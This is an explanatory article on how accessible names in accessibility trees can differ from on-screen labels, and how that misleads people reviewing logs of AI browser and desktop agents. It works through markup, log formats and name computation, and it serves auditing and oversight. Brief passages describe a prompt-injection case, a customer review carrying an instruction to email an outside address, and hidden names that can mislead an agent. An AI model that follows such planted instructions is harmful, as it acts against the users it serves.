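# When accessible names and visible labels differ in accessibility-tree records of agent sessions

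## What an accessibility tree records and what a person sees

An accessibility tree is a description of a page or app, with one node for each element, that a browser or operating system provides to assistive technology. Assistive technology includes screen readers, which speak the contents of a screen or send them to a braille display, and speech-recognition programs, which let a person use a computer by voice. For a control such as a button, link or checkbox, the tree gives its kind and usually a name. AI agents that operate websites and apps now read these trees too, and their session logs often record what an agent clicked by its kind and name in the tree.

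An element's accessible name can differ from the words on the screen. This mismatch has long been a nuisance for disabled users, and it is now also a problem for reviewers, who read the record of an agent's session to judge what the agent did.

### Where the tree comes from

*Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* (2017), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, describes how assistive technology worked before there was an accessibility tree to read. Early programs inferred what an interface meant from how it looked. They might treat a row of labels near the top of a window as a menu, and labels with borders around them as buttons. These inferences were sometimes wrong, and the makers of assistive technology had to update their programs whenever an application changed. Operating system owners therefore built accessibility APIs, through which an application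 reports what its controls are, how they relate to each other and what a user can do with them.

On the web, the browser first turns a page's markup into the DOM (Document Object Model), an internal tree that holds every element, attribute and piece of text. It then builds the accessibility tree from the DOM and passes it to the operating system's accessibility API, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a reference work for web developers. W3C describes the accessibility tree as roughly a subset of the DOM. The browser keeps what assistive technology might need and leaves out much of the rest, so a few words that differ from their neighbours only in style may not get their own node.

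No step in this process compares the tree with what appears on the screen. A page can show a control that the tree lacks. *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026), a W3C working draft, defines "hidden" as absent from the accessibility tree and notes that a page's author can hide an element in this sense while people still see it.

### What one node holds

MDN lists four properties of a node: a name, a role, a state and a description. Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button with the text "Post Comment". Its role is "button", its name is "Post Comment" and its state is "focusable", meaning a user can move the keyboard focus to it. A screen reader announces the role and name from the node.

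The role is the kind of control. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (2023), the current standard, defines it as the "main indicator of type". ARIA is a set of HTML attributes that a page's author can use to set or override roles, names and states in the tree. For example, an author can give an ordinary list item the role of a menu item. The computed role, which is the one in the tree, is then "menuitem", while the DOM still holds a list item. Such an override changes only the accessibility tree.

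A state is a property that can change as someone uses the page, such as whether a checkbox is checked or a section is expanded. Browsers keep track of some states, such as keyboard focus, but the page's author has to manage most ARIA states. W3C gives the example of a menu item that a user can tick. When the user clicks, a script has to switch the "checked" attribute, and the tick image has to change too, either through a style rule tied to that attribute or through further scripts. If the author uses separate scripts and one has a bug, the screen can show a tick while the tree records the item as unchecked.

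Native HTML checkboxes are less prone to this because their native state takes precedence over a conflicting ARIA state. For roles, however, an explicit role attribute overrides the element's default role.

The description adds information to the name. A button for ending a subscription might have the description "You lose access today", which a screen reader would by convention speak right after the name. A log that keeps only the role and name omits the description.

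### The accessible name and the visible label

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible web pages, define "name" and "label", and W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* reprints the definitions. The name, or accessible name, is "text by which software can identify a component within web content to the user". The label is "text or other component with a text alternative" that a page presents to the user for the same purpose. The two definitions are close, as WebAIM's *Decoding Label and Name for Accessibility*, a guide for web developers, points out. The difference is that people see the label and software receives the name.

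The visible label is the on-screen text, in or next to a control, that tells a sighted person what the control is. It is normally the text inside a button, just to the right of a checkbox, or to the left of or above a text field. A page can have a visible label without using HTML's "label" element, and HTML's "name" attribute is unrelated to the accessible name.

According to WCAG's notes, the name and the label are the same "in many (but not all) cases". For example, the browser uses the text of an "Apply now" link as its name. The two differ mostly where an author supplies the name separately. WebAIM's example is a linked picture of the word "Next" with the alternative text "Continue". Nothing happens when someone who controls the computer by voice says "click Next", and a blind user whose sighted colleague tells them to click on Next can find no such link. W3C also warns that a name nobody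 can see may work as a hidden command, which a speech user sets off by accident.

WCAG success criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, requires the accessible name to contain the text of the visible label. It is a Level A criterion, the most basic of WCAG's three levels.

A reviewer with a log and no screenshot is in much the same position as the blind user in WebAIM's example, and has to trust that the name matches what was on the screen. The tree is of little use for checking this. According to W3C's 2017 account, Apple's accessibility API stores a name under one property if the screen shows it and under another if it doesn't, but the other systems it describes use a single property for both.

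### Agents read the same tree

Playwright, a browser-automation tool, has a server that connects language models to a browser and works on the page's accessibility tree, "not pixels". After most actions, the model gets a snapshot, a text rendering of the tree at that moment. One line of the sample in Playwright's *Snapshots* is `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`, which contains a role, a name and a reference. To click an element, the model gives its reference. The server can also turn a reference into test code that identifies the control by role and name alone, such as `getByRole('button', { name: 'Submit' })`, an example in Playwright's *Testing & Assertions*.

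The agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, interprets pages through the same ARIA labels and roles that support screen readers, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*.

Other agents look at screenshots, and some use both screenshots and accessibility trees. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tasks on real desktop systems, supports agents that read a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, and has them click by screen coordinates. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screenshots for maps, drawing surfaces and custom controls that lack ARIA.

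The accessibility tree is popular with builders of agents because it is compact and precise. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* argues that the tree's text takes fewer tokens than a screenshot and supplies each button's role and name, so a model doesn't have to guess which pixels form the button. This precision concerns which element the agent acts on, because a reference identifies exactly one button on the page, but the name attached to that button can still be wrong.

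Playwright's sample page is a to-do list with two items, "Buy groceries" and "Water flowers", each with a checkbox named "Toggle Todo". If a log kept only role and name, a reviewer could not tell which task the agent had ticked off. If the task text counts as the visible label, as W3C's convention for text beside a checkbox suggests, neither checkbox's name contains its label.

### A button with an old name

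Suppose a company sells a subscription, and its account page once had a button that paused the plan. The author gave that button the accessible name "Pause plan". Later the company changed the button so that it cancels the plan, and changed the text on it to "Cancel plan". Nobody changed the attribute that holds the name. The markup now looks like this:

`<button aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</button>`

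The browser takes the button's accessible name from its `aria-label` rather than the text inside it, so the accessibility tree keeps the label's old wording. An agent then clicks the button.

| On the screen | In the accessibility tree | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel plan | role: button; name: "Pause plan"; state: focusable | clicked button "Pause plan" |

W3C says ARIA attributes should not affect how a page looks, so a designer who checks the new page by eye sees a correct button and can easily miss the old accessible name. To find it, someone has to run a screen reader or inspect the element in the browser's developer tools.

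A reviewer who trusts this log can mistake a harmful click for a harmless one. If the user had asked the agent to pause the subscription, the reviewer would see a click on "Pause plan" and conclude that the agent did as it was told, even though the user had lost the subscription.

The opposite mistake is also possible, where a harmless click looks harmful in the log. For example, the button may have once cancelled the plan but now pause it, with "Pause plan" on the screen and the old name "Cancel plan" still in the markup. An agent that works from screenshots clicks the right button. But if the logging software takes its names from the tree, the log records a click on "Cancel plan", and the reviewer wrongly reports that the agent ended a subscription against instructions.

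A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent disobeyed should also consider what it could see. In the first example, an agent that read only the tree had good reason to think it was pausing the plan, but one that read a screenshot could see the words "Cancel plan". The reviewer should judge these agents differently, even though both cancelled the plan and left the same log line. The example assumes that the text on the screen is right, but a page can have a wrong label as easily as a wrong accessible name.

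### Four ways for the tree to differ from the screen

The old name is one of four cases that a reviewer needs to distinguish. The table shows each case on the same account page. The last case has two rows because a role and a state go wrong in different ways.

| Case | On the screen | In the tree | What a reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Cancel plan | button "Pause plan" | The agent paused the plan |
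| Added words | Cancel plan | button "Cancel plan change" | The agent backed out of a change, and the plan goes on |
| Missing name | Cancel plan (a picture of the words) | button, no name | Nothing definite |
| Wrong role | Cancel plan (a button) | link "Cancel plan" | The agent opened a page about cancelling |
| Wrong state | Renew automatically (ticked) | checkbox "Renew automatically", not checked | Renewal is off |

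A **mismatch** is a control whose accessible name does not contain its visible label, even if the two mean the same thing. WebAIM's examples include a picture of "Next" with the name "Continue" and a field labelled "First Name:" with the name "Your Name". A reviewer would lose little information in either case. WebAIM also describes a link with the text "Apply now" and a small PDF icon. The developer sets the ARIA label to "PDF", expecting software to add it to the link text, but it replaces the text. A log would then show a click on a link called "PDF", with nothing to indicate that it was for an application.

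**Added words** are text in the name beyond the visible label. They often help, as in W3C's example of a control labelled "Search" with the name "Search for a value". W3C's *Technique G208* advises authors who want to add context to keep the visible text intact and, in most situations, to put it first. Such a name passes WCAG's Label in Name rule. So does "Cancel plan change" on a button that reads "Cancel plan", although the extra word reverses the meaning. The name still serves the rule's purpose, which is to let a spoken command find its button. But a reviewer also needs the log line to describe the click fairly, and passing the rule doesn't establish that it does.

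A control has a **missing name** when its accessible name is empty. This can happen when the words on a button are an image with no alternative text, or when the markup doesn't link a text field to the words beside it. If the control has a visible label, W3C counts a missing name as a failure of both Label in Name and criterion 4.1.2, which requires controls to have a name. A reviewer can easily spot an entry with no name and look for other evidence, but a mismatched name such as "Pause plan" looks complete, so nothing prompts the reviewer to check it. Any count of how often logs could mislead should therefore separate missing names from mismatches.

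A control can have a good name but a **wrong role or state**. Label in Name doesn't cover roles or states, and a check that compares only names with labels will pass the control. The error can still change how an action reads. People expect a link to take them somewhere and a button to do something, so "clicked link 'Cancel plan'" sounds like a step toward cancelling, when the click may have cancelled the plan. The effect of clicking a checkbox depends on its state before the click. If the tree lists a ticked automatic renewal box as "not checked", a log of the click will seem to show the agent turning renewal on when it actually turned it off.

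## What agent logs keep of an element's name

A log entry such as `clicked button "Pause plan"` doesn't show where the words "Pause plan" came from. They may be the button's accessible name, text from the page, or the model's own description of the intended target. The source depends on the software that wrote the log, so the reviewer's first step is to identify the log's format.

### Playwright snapshots and references

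Playwright MCP, Playwright's server for language models, records an element's name in the snapshot but not in the click. The snapshot has a line such as `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, while the click record contains only the reference, as in `browser_click { target: "e12" }`. Playwright's *Interaction*, an older page on the click tools, calls this field `ref` instead of `target`, and a reviewer may see either. In both versions, the reviewer has to look up the name in the snapshot.

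A reference is unique only within one snapshot and expires when the page changes, so the reviewer has to look it up in the right snapshot. In Playwright's sample to-do list, the page footer is `e12` when the list has one item; in a second sample, with two items, it is `e18`. Most tools return a new snapshot after they act, so the reviewer usually needs the last one before the click. The snapshot returned with the click describes the page afterwards, when the button may have a new name or be gone. If an agent uses an expired reference, the tool returns an error, and a reviewer should not count that entry as a click.

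Some session records contain no snapshots. Playwright has a setting that stops tools from attaching snapshots to their responses, and an agent can also save a snapshot to a file instead of receiving it. The command-line version of Playwright writes each snapshot to a file and puts only a link in its response. If whoever stored the log kept the responses but not the files, the reviewer may have an element reference such as `e12` but not the element's name.

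A stored snapshot may cover only part of the page, because an agent can request one branch of the tree, limit the depth, or search for text and get back only the matching lines with a little context. In those cases, a reviewer should be careful about claims that the agent "must have seen" a warning elsewhere on the page.

In a snapshot line, the accessible name comes right after the role and before any colon. Text after the colon is the element's text or a field's value, but it is easy to mistake for the name. For example, Playwright's *Snapshot testing* gives the line `textbox: Enter your name` for a field that has no accessible name and whose current value is "Enter your name". Quotation marks don't reliably identify a name either, because the command-line version also puts them around ordinary text, as in `text: "Buy groceries"`.

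Developers use the same format for test templates, which they compare with a page's tree. In a template they can leave out a name or replace it with a search pattern between slashes. A bare `button` in a stored snapshot means that the name was missing, but in a template it may mean only that the developer chose not to check the name.

A Playwright log often also contains generated code. By default, each response includes code that would repeat the action, such as `getByRole('checkbox', { name: 'Toggle Todo' }).click()` in Playwright's sample. The name in this code is the same accessible name that appears in the snapshot, so a reviewer who finds it in both places still has only one piece of evidence. The code for text fields can be more useful. When the agent typed a task into the field "What needs to be done?", the generated code was `getByPlaceholder('What needs to be done?')`. A placeholder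 is the hint inside an empty field, so these words were probably on the screen until someone typed over them.

An agent may also click without a reference by putting a selector, which is an instruction for finding an element, in the `target` field. If the selector is `text=Sign in`, the words come from the model, and a successful click suggests that the page contained them. If it is `#submit`, the log has only an identifier from the markup, which people never see.

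When an agent works from screenshots, it can click with `browser_mouse_click_xy`, and the log then holds two coordinates and no name. A Playwright option adds each element's position and size to its snapshot line, in the form `[box=x,y,width,height]`. The reviewer can use these numbers to find which element the agent clicked, then locate it in a screenshot and read its visible label.

### Descriptions that the model writes

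The click call can also include a description of the element, separate from its accessible name and visible label. Glama's *browser_click*, a directory entry for the tool from Microsoft, Playwright's developer, lists an optional field called `element` for a "human-readable element description used to obtain permission to interact with the element". Playwright listed this field beside `ref` when it documented the server's tools in its code, but the *Interaction* page omits it. Cloudflare's version of the server, which Glama also lists, requires the description. Some logs will therefore have a description for every click and others will have none.

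The model writes this description when it makes the call. For the account page with the old name, a record could contain three wordings for one button:

- The screen has "Cancel plan".
- The snapshot has `button "Pause plan" [ref=e12]`.
- The click has `browser_click { element: "Subscription button", target: "e12" }`.

The model may have copied its description from the tree, taken it from a screenshot, or made up a phrase for what the button seemed to do. The format doesn't require the button's actual words. The reference determines which element is clicked, so a poor description doesn't change the target.

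Descriptions can look exactly like names. In the samples for Playwright's checking tools, which also take an `element` field, the descriptions are as short as "Email" and "Accept terms". If a log viewer shows such a call as "clicked Accept terms", the reviewer needs the original call to see which field the words came from.

A description is still good evidence of how the model presented its action. If an agent that read only the tree described the "Pause plan" button as "Cancel subscription button", it had some reason to expect a cancellation. The reviewer should look for that reason in the rest of the snapshot and in the task.

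If the software displays the description when it asks a person for permission, the person approves the model's wording and may never see the element's accessible name or visible label. A user who allows a click on "Pause plan button" has not agreed to cancel the plan, even if that is what the button does.

### Whether the visible text survives

The log of the account page would be much less misleading if the snapshot kept both the button's old name, "Pause plan", and its text, "Cancel plan". The documentation for Playwright's checking tools gives a line format with room for both, `role "Accessible Name": {TEXT}`. In Playwright's snapshot guide, one list has the `aria-label` "Main Features", and the snapshot keeps the text of the list's items under that name. Debian's copy of a Playwright test file, *test_page_aria_snapshot.py*, shows the same behavior with a list named "my list".

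A list is an easier case than a button, though, because a button normally takes its name from the text inside it. Snapshot software has a reason to drop that text, which would otherwise appear twice on the line. Docs.rs' *browser-use 0.2.3*, a browser-automation library with code based on Playwright's snapshot script, contains a rule for this. The code deletes the text under a node only if it is the node's sole content and is identical to the name. "Cancel plan" differs from "Pause plan", so it would stay, and in Playwright's format the line would be:

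`button "Pause plan" [ref=e12]: Cancel plan`

This evidence is strong but indirect, because the library is an adaptation and Playwright's own code may differ between versions. To settle the question for a particular log, a reviewer can open a page with only this button in the same version of Playwright and take a snapshot.

If the rule holds, a reviewer can often spot a mismatch without a screenshot by looking for buttons and links with different words before and after the colon. A log that stores only the role and name lacks this evidence. In text fields, the same pattern usually doesn't indicate a mismatch, because the words after the colon are what someone typed, such as an address in a field labelled "Email".

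Vitest, another testing tool, has a similar format that treats placeholders the same way, according to its guide *ARIA Snapshots*. A search field with the placeholder "Search" and the `aria-label` "Search products" appears as `textbox "Search products"`, with `/placeholder: Search` on the line below. Vitest leaves out the placeholder when it is the same as the name.

A snapshot can record the visible label beside a control as a separate line. In Playwright's to-do list, "Buy groceries" appears directly after its checkbox and inside the same list item. The snapshot doesn't link the two, so the reviewer has to infer from their positions that the text belongs to the checkbox.

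Some visible labels never reach the snapshot because, according to Vitest, it omits whatever the tree excludes, including content marked with `aria-hidden`. Suppose the button on the account page contained the words "Cancel plan" in an `aria-hidden` element. People would still see them, but the line would be only `button "Pause plan" [ref=e12]`. A picture of the words would have the same effect. So when a line has nothing after the name, the visible text may have been identical to the name or absent from the tree.

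Snapshots can also contain elements that people cannot see. A later Playwright change, *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot*, reduced this problem. Its test page has three buttons, the middle one with no width or height, and the expected snapshot contains only the other two. Logs from before the change may list controls that were not visible on the page.

### When one line covers several elements

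Even a complete snapshot has fewer nodes than the page has elements. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that protects browser agents from malicious page content, reports that Playwright MCP often collapses several elements into one node. For example, it may merge an element without an ARIA role into its parent. The adapted code in Docs.rs does this with a simple inline element that contains only text, adding its text to the parent's text and creating no node for the element.

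Joining text from separate elements into one string does no harm when one element is just a bold word in a sentence, but it matters when the text comes from different people. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a shop page where the shop wrote "Latest review:" and a customer wrote the review, which included an instruction to email an outside address. The page's markup keeps the customer's words in their own element, but the snapshot combines them with the shop's words in one string.

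A button's name can combine sources in the same way. A site might label a button with its own word "Follow" and a display name that another user chose. If the display name is "and accept all terms", the log contains a click on "Follow and accept all terms". The reviewer cannot tell from the snapshot where the site's wording ends, and could blame the agent for accepting terms that did not exist. The page source, if the session record includes it, would show where the display name begins.

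Zverev and colleagues needed this boundary for their defence, so they modified Playwright to record it. Their version keeps the ordinary snapshot and adds a list of text ranges, each marked with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. It records the marks for the element behind each reference separately, because a trusted button can contain untrusted text. A reviewer with such a log could tell the site's words from another user's if the site had marked them correctly, but the ranges would not show which words were visible.

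SPIDES also changes what the agent reads by replacing untrusted or confidential text with a variable, so the line with the review becomes `paragraph "Latest review: [var_2]"`. The page had words there that the system withheld, so a reviewer should not mistake the variable for a missing name. The agent can ask for the words with the `inspect_variable` tool. It may have done this before it clicked, so the reviewer has to check for that call to establish what the agent knew at the time.

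### Numbered nodes and desktop trees

Logs in the style of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, record much the same information in a different notation. They put a number before each node, as in `[42] button 'Submit'`, and the agent acts with `click [42]`. The quoted words are again the accessible name. To see which element an action refers to, the reviewer has to find its number in the observation the agent had just received. Ordinary page text appears on separate lines with the role `StaticText`, so the visible text of a mismatched button may be on a line nearby.

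Desktop environments such as OSWorld store the tree as XML. A simplified entry for a button is `<push-button name="Submit">`, and full entries usually also give its state, position and size. On Linux the tree comes through AT-SPI, the system's accessibility API, and covers desktop programs as well as web pages. OSWorld's agents click at screen coordinates, so the recorded click doesn't include the element's name. A reviewer has to get the name by finding the element at that point in the tree.

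When windows overlap, a reviewer who doesn't know their stacking order could match a click to a button that another window was covering. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built a defence on OSWorld's tree and had to add the stacking order, along with link targets and the positions of off-screen elements.

The element may also be absent from the tree. Seip and colleagues describe visible regions that the tree omits and others that it represents only by a placeholder or an empty container. An `aria-owns` attribute can also move a node to a different parent, so its position in the tree doesn't reliably show its position on the page. If no element fits the click closely, the reviewer should treat the name as unknown rather than use the name of a neighbour or of a large container around the point.

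### An attribute for the source of a name

Most of these formats give a name without its source. A Linux tree can include two attributes about the source: `explicit-name` marks a name that the author supplied explicitly, and `name-from` gives the kind of source. For example, `name-from="tooltip"` means that the name is the text that appears when the pointer rests on the control.

If the attribute shows that the name came from a tooltip, the name was probably not on the screen when the agent looked, and any visible label has to come from somewhere else. If it shows that the name came from the element's contents, the name is more likely to match what a person saw. The two may still differ, because a browser can include hidden text or an image's alternative text in the name.

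These attributes don't contain the visible label. An author can also explicitly set a name identical to the label, so `explicit-name` doesn't prove a mismatch. The attributes mainly help a reviewer with hundreds of clicks decide which names to check first. Playwright's documented line format has a place for the role, the name and states such as `checked`, but no equivalent of `name-from`.

The table lists the forms a reviewer is likely to meet.

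| Log form | Whose wording it is | Can the reviewer recover the visible label? |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright snapshot line, `button "Pause plan"` | Accessible name | Often, from text after the colon or on a nearby line |
| Reference alone, `target: "e12"` | Nobody's | Only with the snapshot from before the click |
| `element` description in a click | The model's | No |
| Text selector, `text=Sign in` | The model's, matched against the page | Partly, if the click succeeded |
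| Generated code, `getByRole(…)` | Accessible name | No |
| Generated code, `getByPlaceholder(…)` | The page author's hint text | Probably, if the field was empty |
| Screen coordinates | Nobody's | Only with a screenshot, or with a tree that gives positions |
| WebArena-style node, `[42] button 'Submit'` | Accessible name | Sometimes, from nearby `StaticText` lines |
| Desktop XML, `<push-button name="Submit">` | Accessible name | Sometimes, from other text in the tree; `name-from` can indicate whether to look further |

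## How a browser computes the name, and why it departs from the visible text

A browser works out a control's accessible name from the markup by checking possible sources in a fixed order, normally stopping at the first one that contains text. A reviewer with the page source can follow the same order to find where a logged name came from and judge whether the same words were on the screen.

W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft that will eventually replace version 1.1, sets out this order. The browser takes one element and produces a plain text string, which becomes the element's name in the accessibility tree.

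### The order of sources

The browser first checks the element's role, because some roles cannot have a name. WebAIM gives `<span>`, `<div>` and `<p>` as examples of elements that have no name unless an author adds a suitable role. For other elements, the browser goes through these steps:

1. If the element is hidden, it contributes no text, unless another element's label refers to it.
2. If the element has an `aria-labelledby` attribute, the browser finds the other elements whose ids it lists, takes the text of each in turn and joins the pieces with spaces.
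3. If the element is a control inside another control's label, the browser uses its current value.
4. If the element has an `aria-label` attribute, the browser uses the text in it, provided that it contains more than spaces.
5. If HTML has its own way to label the element, such as `alt` for an image or `<label>` for a form field, the browser uses that.
6. If the role allows it, the browser uses the element's contents, including text that a style sheet adds and the alternative text of any images.
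7. If nothing else has produced any text, the browser uses the tooltip, which in HTML is the `title` attribute.

A source higher on the list overrides the ones below it. W3C's guidance on Label in Name warns that `aria-label` and `aria-labelledby` override the visible text even when the author has correctly linked that text to the control. A form field with a correctly linked label can therefore appear in the log under a different name.

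The replacement can also affect only part of a name. In step 6 the browser applies the whole procedure again to each element inside the button, so an `aria-label` on an inner element replaces only that element's text. For example, this button reads "Cancel plan" on the screen, but its name is "Pause plan":

`<button><span aria-label="Pause">Cancel</span> plan</button>`

Step 3 can put a user's own input into a name. Suppose a checkbox has a label with a small text field in the middle of it:

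`<label><input type="checkbox"> Pause for <input value="3"> months</label>`

The checkbox's name is "Pause for 3 months". If the agent changes the 3 to a 6, the name becomes "Pause for 6 months", so snapshots taken before and after the change will show different names for the same checkbox. A reviewer who matches controls across snapshots by name alone could mistake it for two checkboxes.

### The account page's button, step by step

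The button from the account page had this markup:

`<button aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</button>`

Its role is "button", which can have a name. The button isn't hidden, has no `aria-labelledby`, and isn't part of another control's label, so the browser skips the first three steps. At step 4 it finds "Pause plan" in the `aria-label` and returns that, so it never reaches step 6, where it would have found "Cancel plan".

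Small changes to the markup change the computed name. In the table, "h" is the id of another element, which contains the text "Change plan".

| Markup | Accessible name | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `<button aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</button>` | Pause plan | `aria-label` |
| `<button aria-label=" ">Cancel plan</button>` | Cancel plan | Contents, because the `aria-label` is only a space |
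| `<button aria-labelledby="h" aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</button>` | Change plan | The element with the id "h" |
| The same button after a developer deletes element "h" | Pause plan | `aria-label`, because the reference no longer leads anywhere |
| `<button title="You lose access today">Cancel plan</button>` | Cancel plan | Contents; the `title` becomes the description |
| `<button title="You lose access today"></button>` | You lose access today | `title` |

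In the fourth row, the button's markup is the same as in the third, but its name changed because of an edit elsewhere on the page. A reviewer therefore needs the whole page as it was at the time of the click, not just the button's markup.

A reviewer who has a full copy of the page doesn't have to do this by hand. According to WebAIM, Chrome's developer tools show all the possible sources of an element's name and which one the browser used.

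### Text that people cannot see

In step 1, "hidden" covers only text that an author has turned off with CSS settings such as `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, and anything marked `aria-hidden="true"`. It doesn't cover fully transparent text, text positioned off the screen or text behind another object. W3C notes that such text stays in the accessibility tree and that off-screen text can name an on-screen control.

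Suppose the account page's button contains the words "Pause plan" in transparent text, with a picture of the words "Cancel plan" on top. If the picture has no alternative text, the button's name is "Pause plan". This markup contains no ARIA, so a reviewer who searches the page source only for `aria-label` would miss the cause.

Text that counts as hidden can still supply a name if an `aria-labelledby` attribute points to it:

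`<span id="old" style="display:none">Pause plan</span>`
`<button aria-labelledby="old">Cancel plan</button>`

This button's name is "Pause plan". W3C deliberately allows a name to differ from the visible text, so that authors can give screen reader users wording that doesn't appear on the page. Authors can also use this to mislead an agent.

Under this rule, hiding the referenced element can make the name longer. Suppose the element contains "Cancel or pause plan", with the words "or pause" hidden. If the element itself is visible, the browser leaves out the hidden words and the name is "Cancel plan". If an author then hides the whole element, the browser has to include everything inside it, and the name becomes "Cancel or pause plan".

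A reviewer who finds a logged name in the page source should check whether that text was visible before treating it as the label.

### Fields, images and submit buttons

The general procedure leaves some details to HTML. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2022) gives the order in which a browser checks the sources of a name for each kind of element. This version is a draft. W3C's *CSS Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* refers to a newer one from May 2026, which a reviewer should consult if a case depends on a small detail. In the table, "ARIA" means `aria-labelledby` followed by `aria-label`.

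| Element | Order of sources |
|---|---|
| Text field | ARIA, `<label>`, `title`, `placeholder` |
| Checkbox or drop-down list | ARIA, `<label>`, `title` |
| Button or link | ARIA, contents, `title` |
| Image | ARIA, `alt`, `title` |
| Submit button written as an `<input>` | ARIA, `value`, the browser's own word for "submit" |
| Picture that submits a form | ARIA, `alt`, `title`, the browser's own words for "Submit Query" |

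The placeholder comes last because browser makers added it as a repair. Faulkner (2015), an editor of the HTML mappings, called it a "repair mechanism" on a W3C mailing list and explained that its place in the order followed existing browser behavior. In a Mozilla bug report, a Firefox developer argued that leaving a field without any name is much worse for users than using its placeholder as the name, and noted that Chrome already did this.

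This fallback matters when an agent fills in a form. If a field's placeholder is an example, such as "jane@example.com", the log could show the agent typing into a field with that name. The words "Work email" might be right above the field on the screen, but the browser doesn't use them unless the author has linked them to the field with a `<label>`.

The last two rows can produce names that nobody wrote for the page. Suppose the account page's submit button is a picture of the words "Cancel plan" with no alternative text. The browser names the button "Submit Query", or the equivalent in the browser's language. A reviewer will not find these words in the page source, and if the page is in another language, they can look as if they came from a different site.

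Headings and group labels are normally not part of a control's name. A page might have one section for a magazine subscription and one for a newspaper subscription, each with a "Cancel" button. The log records both buttons as "Cancel", which matches the visible label, but the reviewer can't tell from the name which subscription the agent cancelled.

### ARIA labels added over visible text

A developer can distinguish the two "Cancel" buttons by giving one the `aria-label` "Cancel magazine". This makes the log clearer, but the page now stores the button's wording in two places, so the name can go out of date, as "Pause plan" did.

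The NHS's *The visible label must be included in the accessible name* advises web teams to avoid redundant ARIA labels, partly because content editors may change the visible text and forget the `aria-label`, or have no way to change it. For instance, an editing tool might have a box for a button's text but none for its accessible name, so an editor who notices the error would need a developer to fix it.

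The wording can also go out of date within a single session. Many buttons change their text after each click, such as one that pauses a plan and then resumes it. The button might start out like this:

`<button aria-label="Pause plan">Pause plan</button>`

When the agent clicks it, a script changes the text but not the attribute:

`<button aria-label="Pause plan">Resume plan</button>`

If the agent clicks again, the log shows two clicks on "Pause plan". A reviewer might conclude that the first click failed and the agent tried again, when the agent had paused the plan and then resumed it. Testing the page before the first click would not reveal the mismatch, because the name and the text match at that point.

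Some developers keep the name the same on purpose and record the change in a state instead. They can add `aria-pressed="true"`, which makes the button a toggle and marks it as pressed. A second click on `button "Pause plan"` then turns the pause off. A reviewer can understand this if the log includes the state, but a log with only roles and names will again show two identical clicks.

### Reused components and duplicate ids

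Developers usually build pages from components, which are pieces of interface code that they write once and use many times. A component for plan buttons might let them set the visible text but contain a fixed `aria-label`:

`<button aria-label="Pause plan">{text}</button>`

The page would then have three buttons with the visible text "Pause plan", "Cancel plan" and "Change plan", all named "Pause plan". An agent that clicks all three appears to click the same button three times. If the snapshot keeps the visible text after the colon, a reviewer can recognise this error because several buttons in a row have the same name but different text.

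Copying a component can also duplicate its ids. An id should occur only once on a page, because attributes such as `aria-labelledby` use it to find an element. If two elements have the same id, the browser normally takes the first. Here a developer has copied a heading and button without changing the id:

`<h3 id="plan">Magazine</h3> <button aria-labelledby="plan">Cancel</button>`
`<h3 id="plan">Newspaper</h3> <button aria-labelledby="plan">Cancel</button>`

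Both buttons get the name "Magazine". When the agent cancels the newspaper, the log shows a click on "Magazine", and the reviewer may think the agent cancelled the wrong subscription. The name also leaves out the word "Cancel", because the developer listed only the heading's id.

In forms, a duplicate id can damage the names of two fields. Suppose the fields for an email address and a phone number both have the id "contact", and each has a `<label>` that refers to that id. Both labels attach to the first field. Under W3C's rules, multiple labels are joined in the order they appear on the page, so the first field is named "Email Phone". The second field has no label, so it takes its name from its `title` or placeholder, or has no name. A reviewer who reads that the agent typed an address into "Email Phone" has little reason to suspect a problem with the next field.

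### Translation and accessibility overlays

Some software changes a page after the browser has loaded it. Translation software is one example. If it translates the text on a Spanish account page but not the attributes, this button:

`<button aria-label="Cancelar plan">Cancelar plan</button>`

becomes this one:

`<button aria-label="Cancelar plan">Cancel plan</button>`

The name and the visible label no longer match, although the author made no mistake and the two mean the same thing. The name may describe the button's function more accurately, because it keeps the author's own words while the visible text could be a mistranslation.

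Whether this happens depends on which attributes the translation software changes, which can vary by version. A reviewer can find out by loading a test button in the same browser version and translating the page. The test is worth running when a button's name is in a different language from the text around it.

An accessibility overlay is a third-party script that a site's owner adds to make the site more accessible. An overlay that gives names to unlabelled controls has to get the words from somewhere, and it may guess. Suppose a button shows a picture of the words "Cancel plan", but the image file is still called `pause-plan.png` because the designer replaced the picture and kept the file name. An overlay that used the file name would produce this:

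`<button aria-label="Pause plan"><img src="pause-plan.png"></button>`

Without the overlay, the log would have shown a missing name instead of a wrong one.

An overlay's `aria-label` is not in the HTML that the site's server sent. A reviewer who has only the network traffic from the session could fail to find "Pause plan" in the page's HTML and suspect the agent of making it up. The reviewer needs either the overlay's code or a copy of the DOM, which includes changes made by scripts.

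### Words drawn by CSS or pictures

A style sheet can add words to a button with the CSS pseudo-elements `::before` and `::after`. For example, the markup may contain only `<button class="end">plan</button>`, while the style sheet contains this rule:

`.end::before { content: "Cancel "; }`

Suppose a button's HTML contains only the word "plan", and the style sheet adds "Cancel" before it, so people see "Cancel plan". Under W3C's procedure, the browser includes the added text when it computes a name from the button's contents, so the name is also "Cancel plan". A reviewer who reads the HTML without the style sheet would see only "plan" and could wrongly report a mismatch.

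If an element has an `aria-label`, the browser leaves text added by the style sheet out of the name, just as it leaves out the element's ordinary contents. Someone can therefore also change the visible wording in the style sheet without changing the name.

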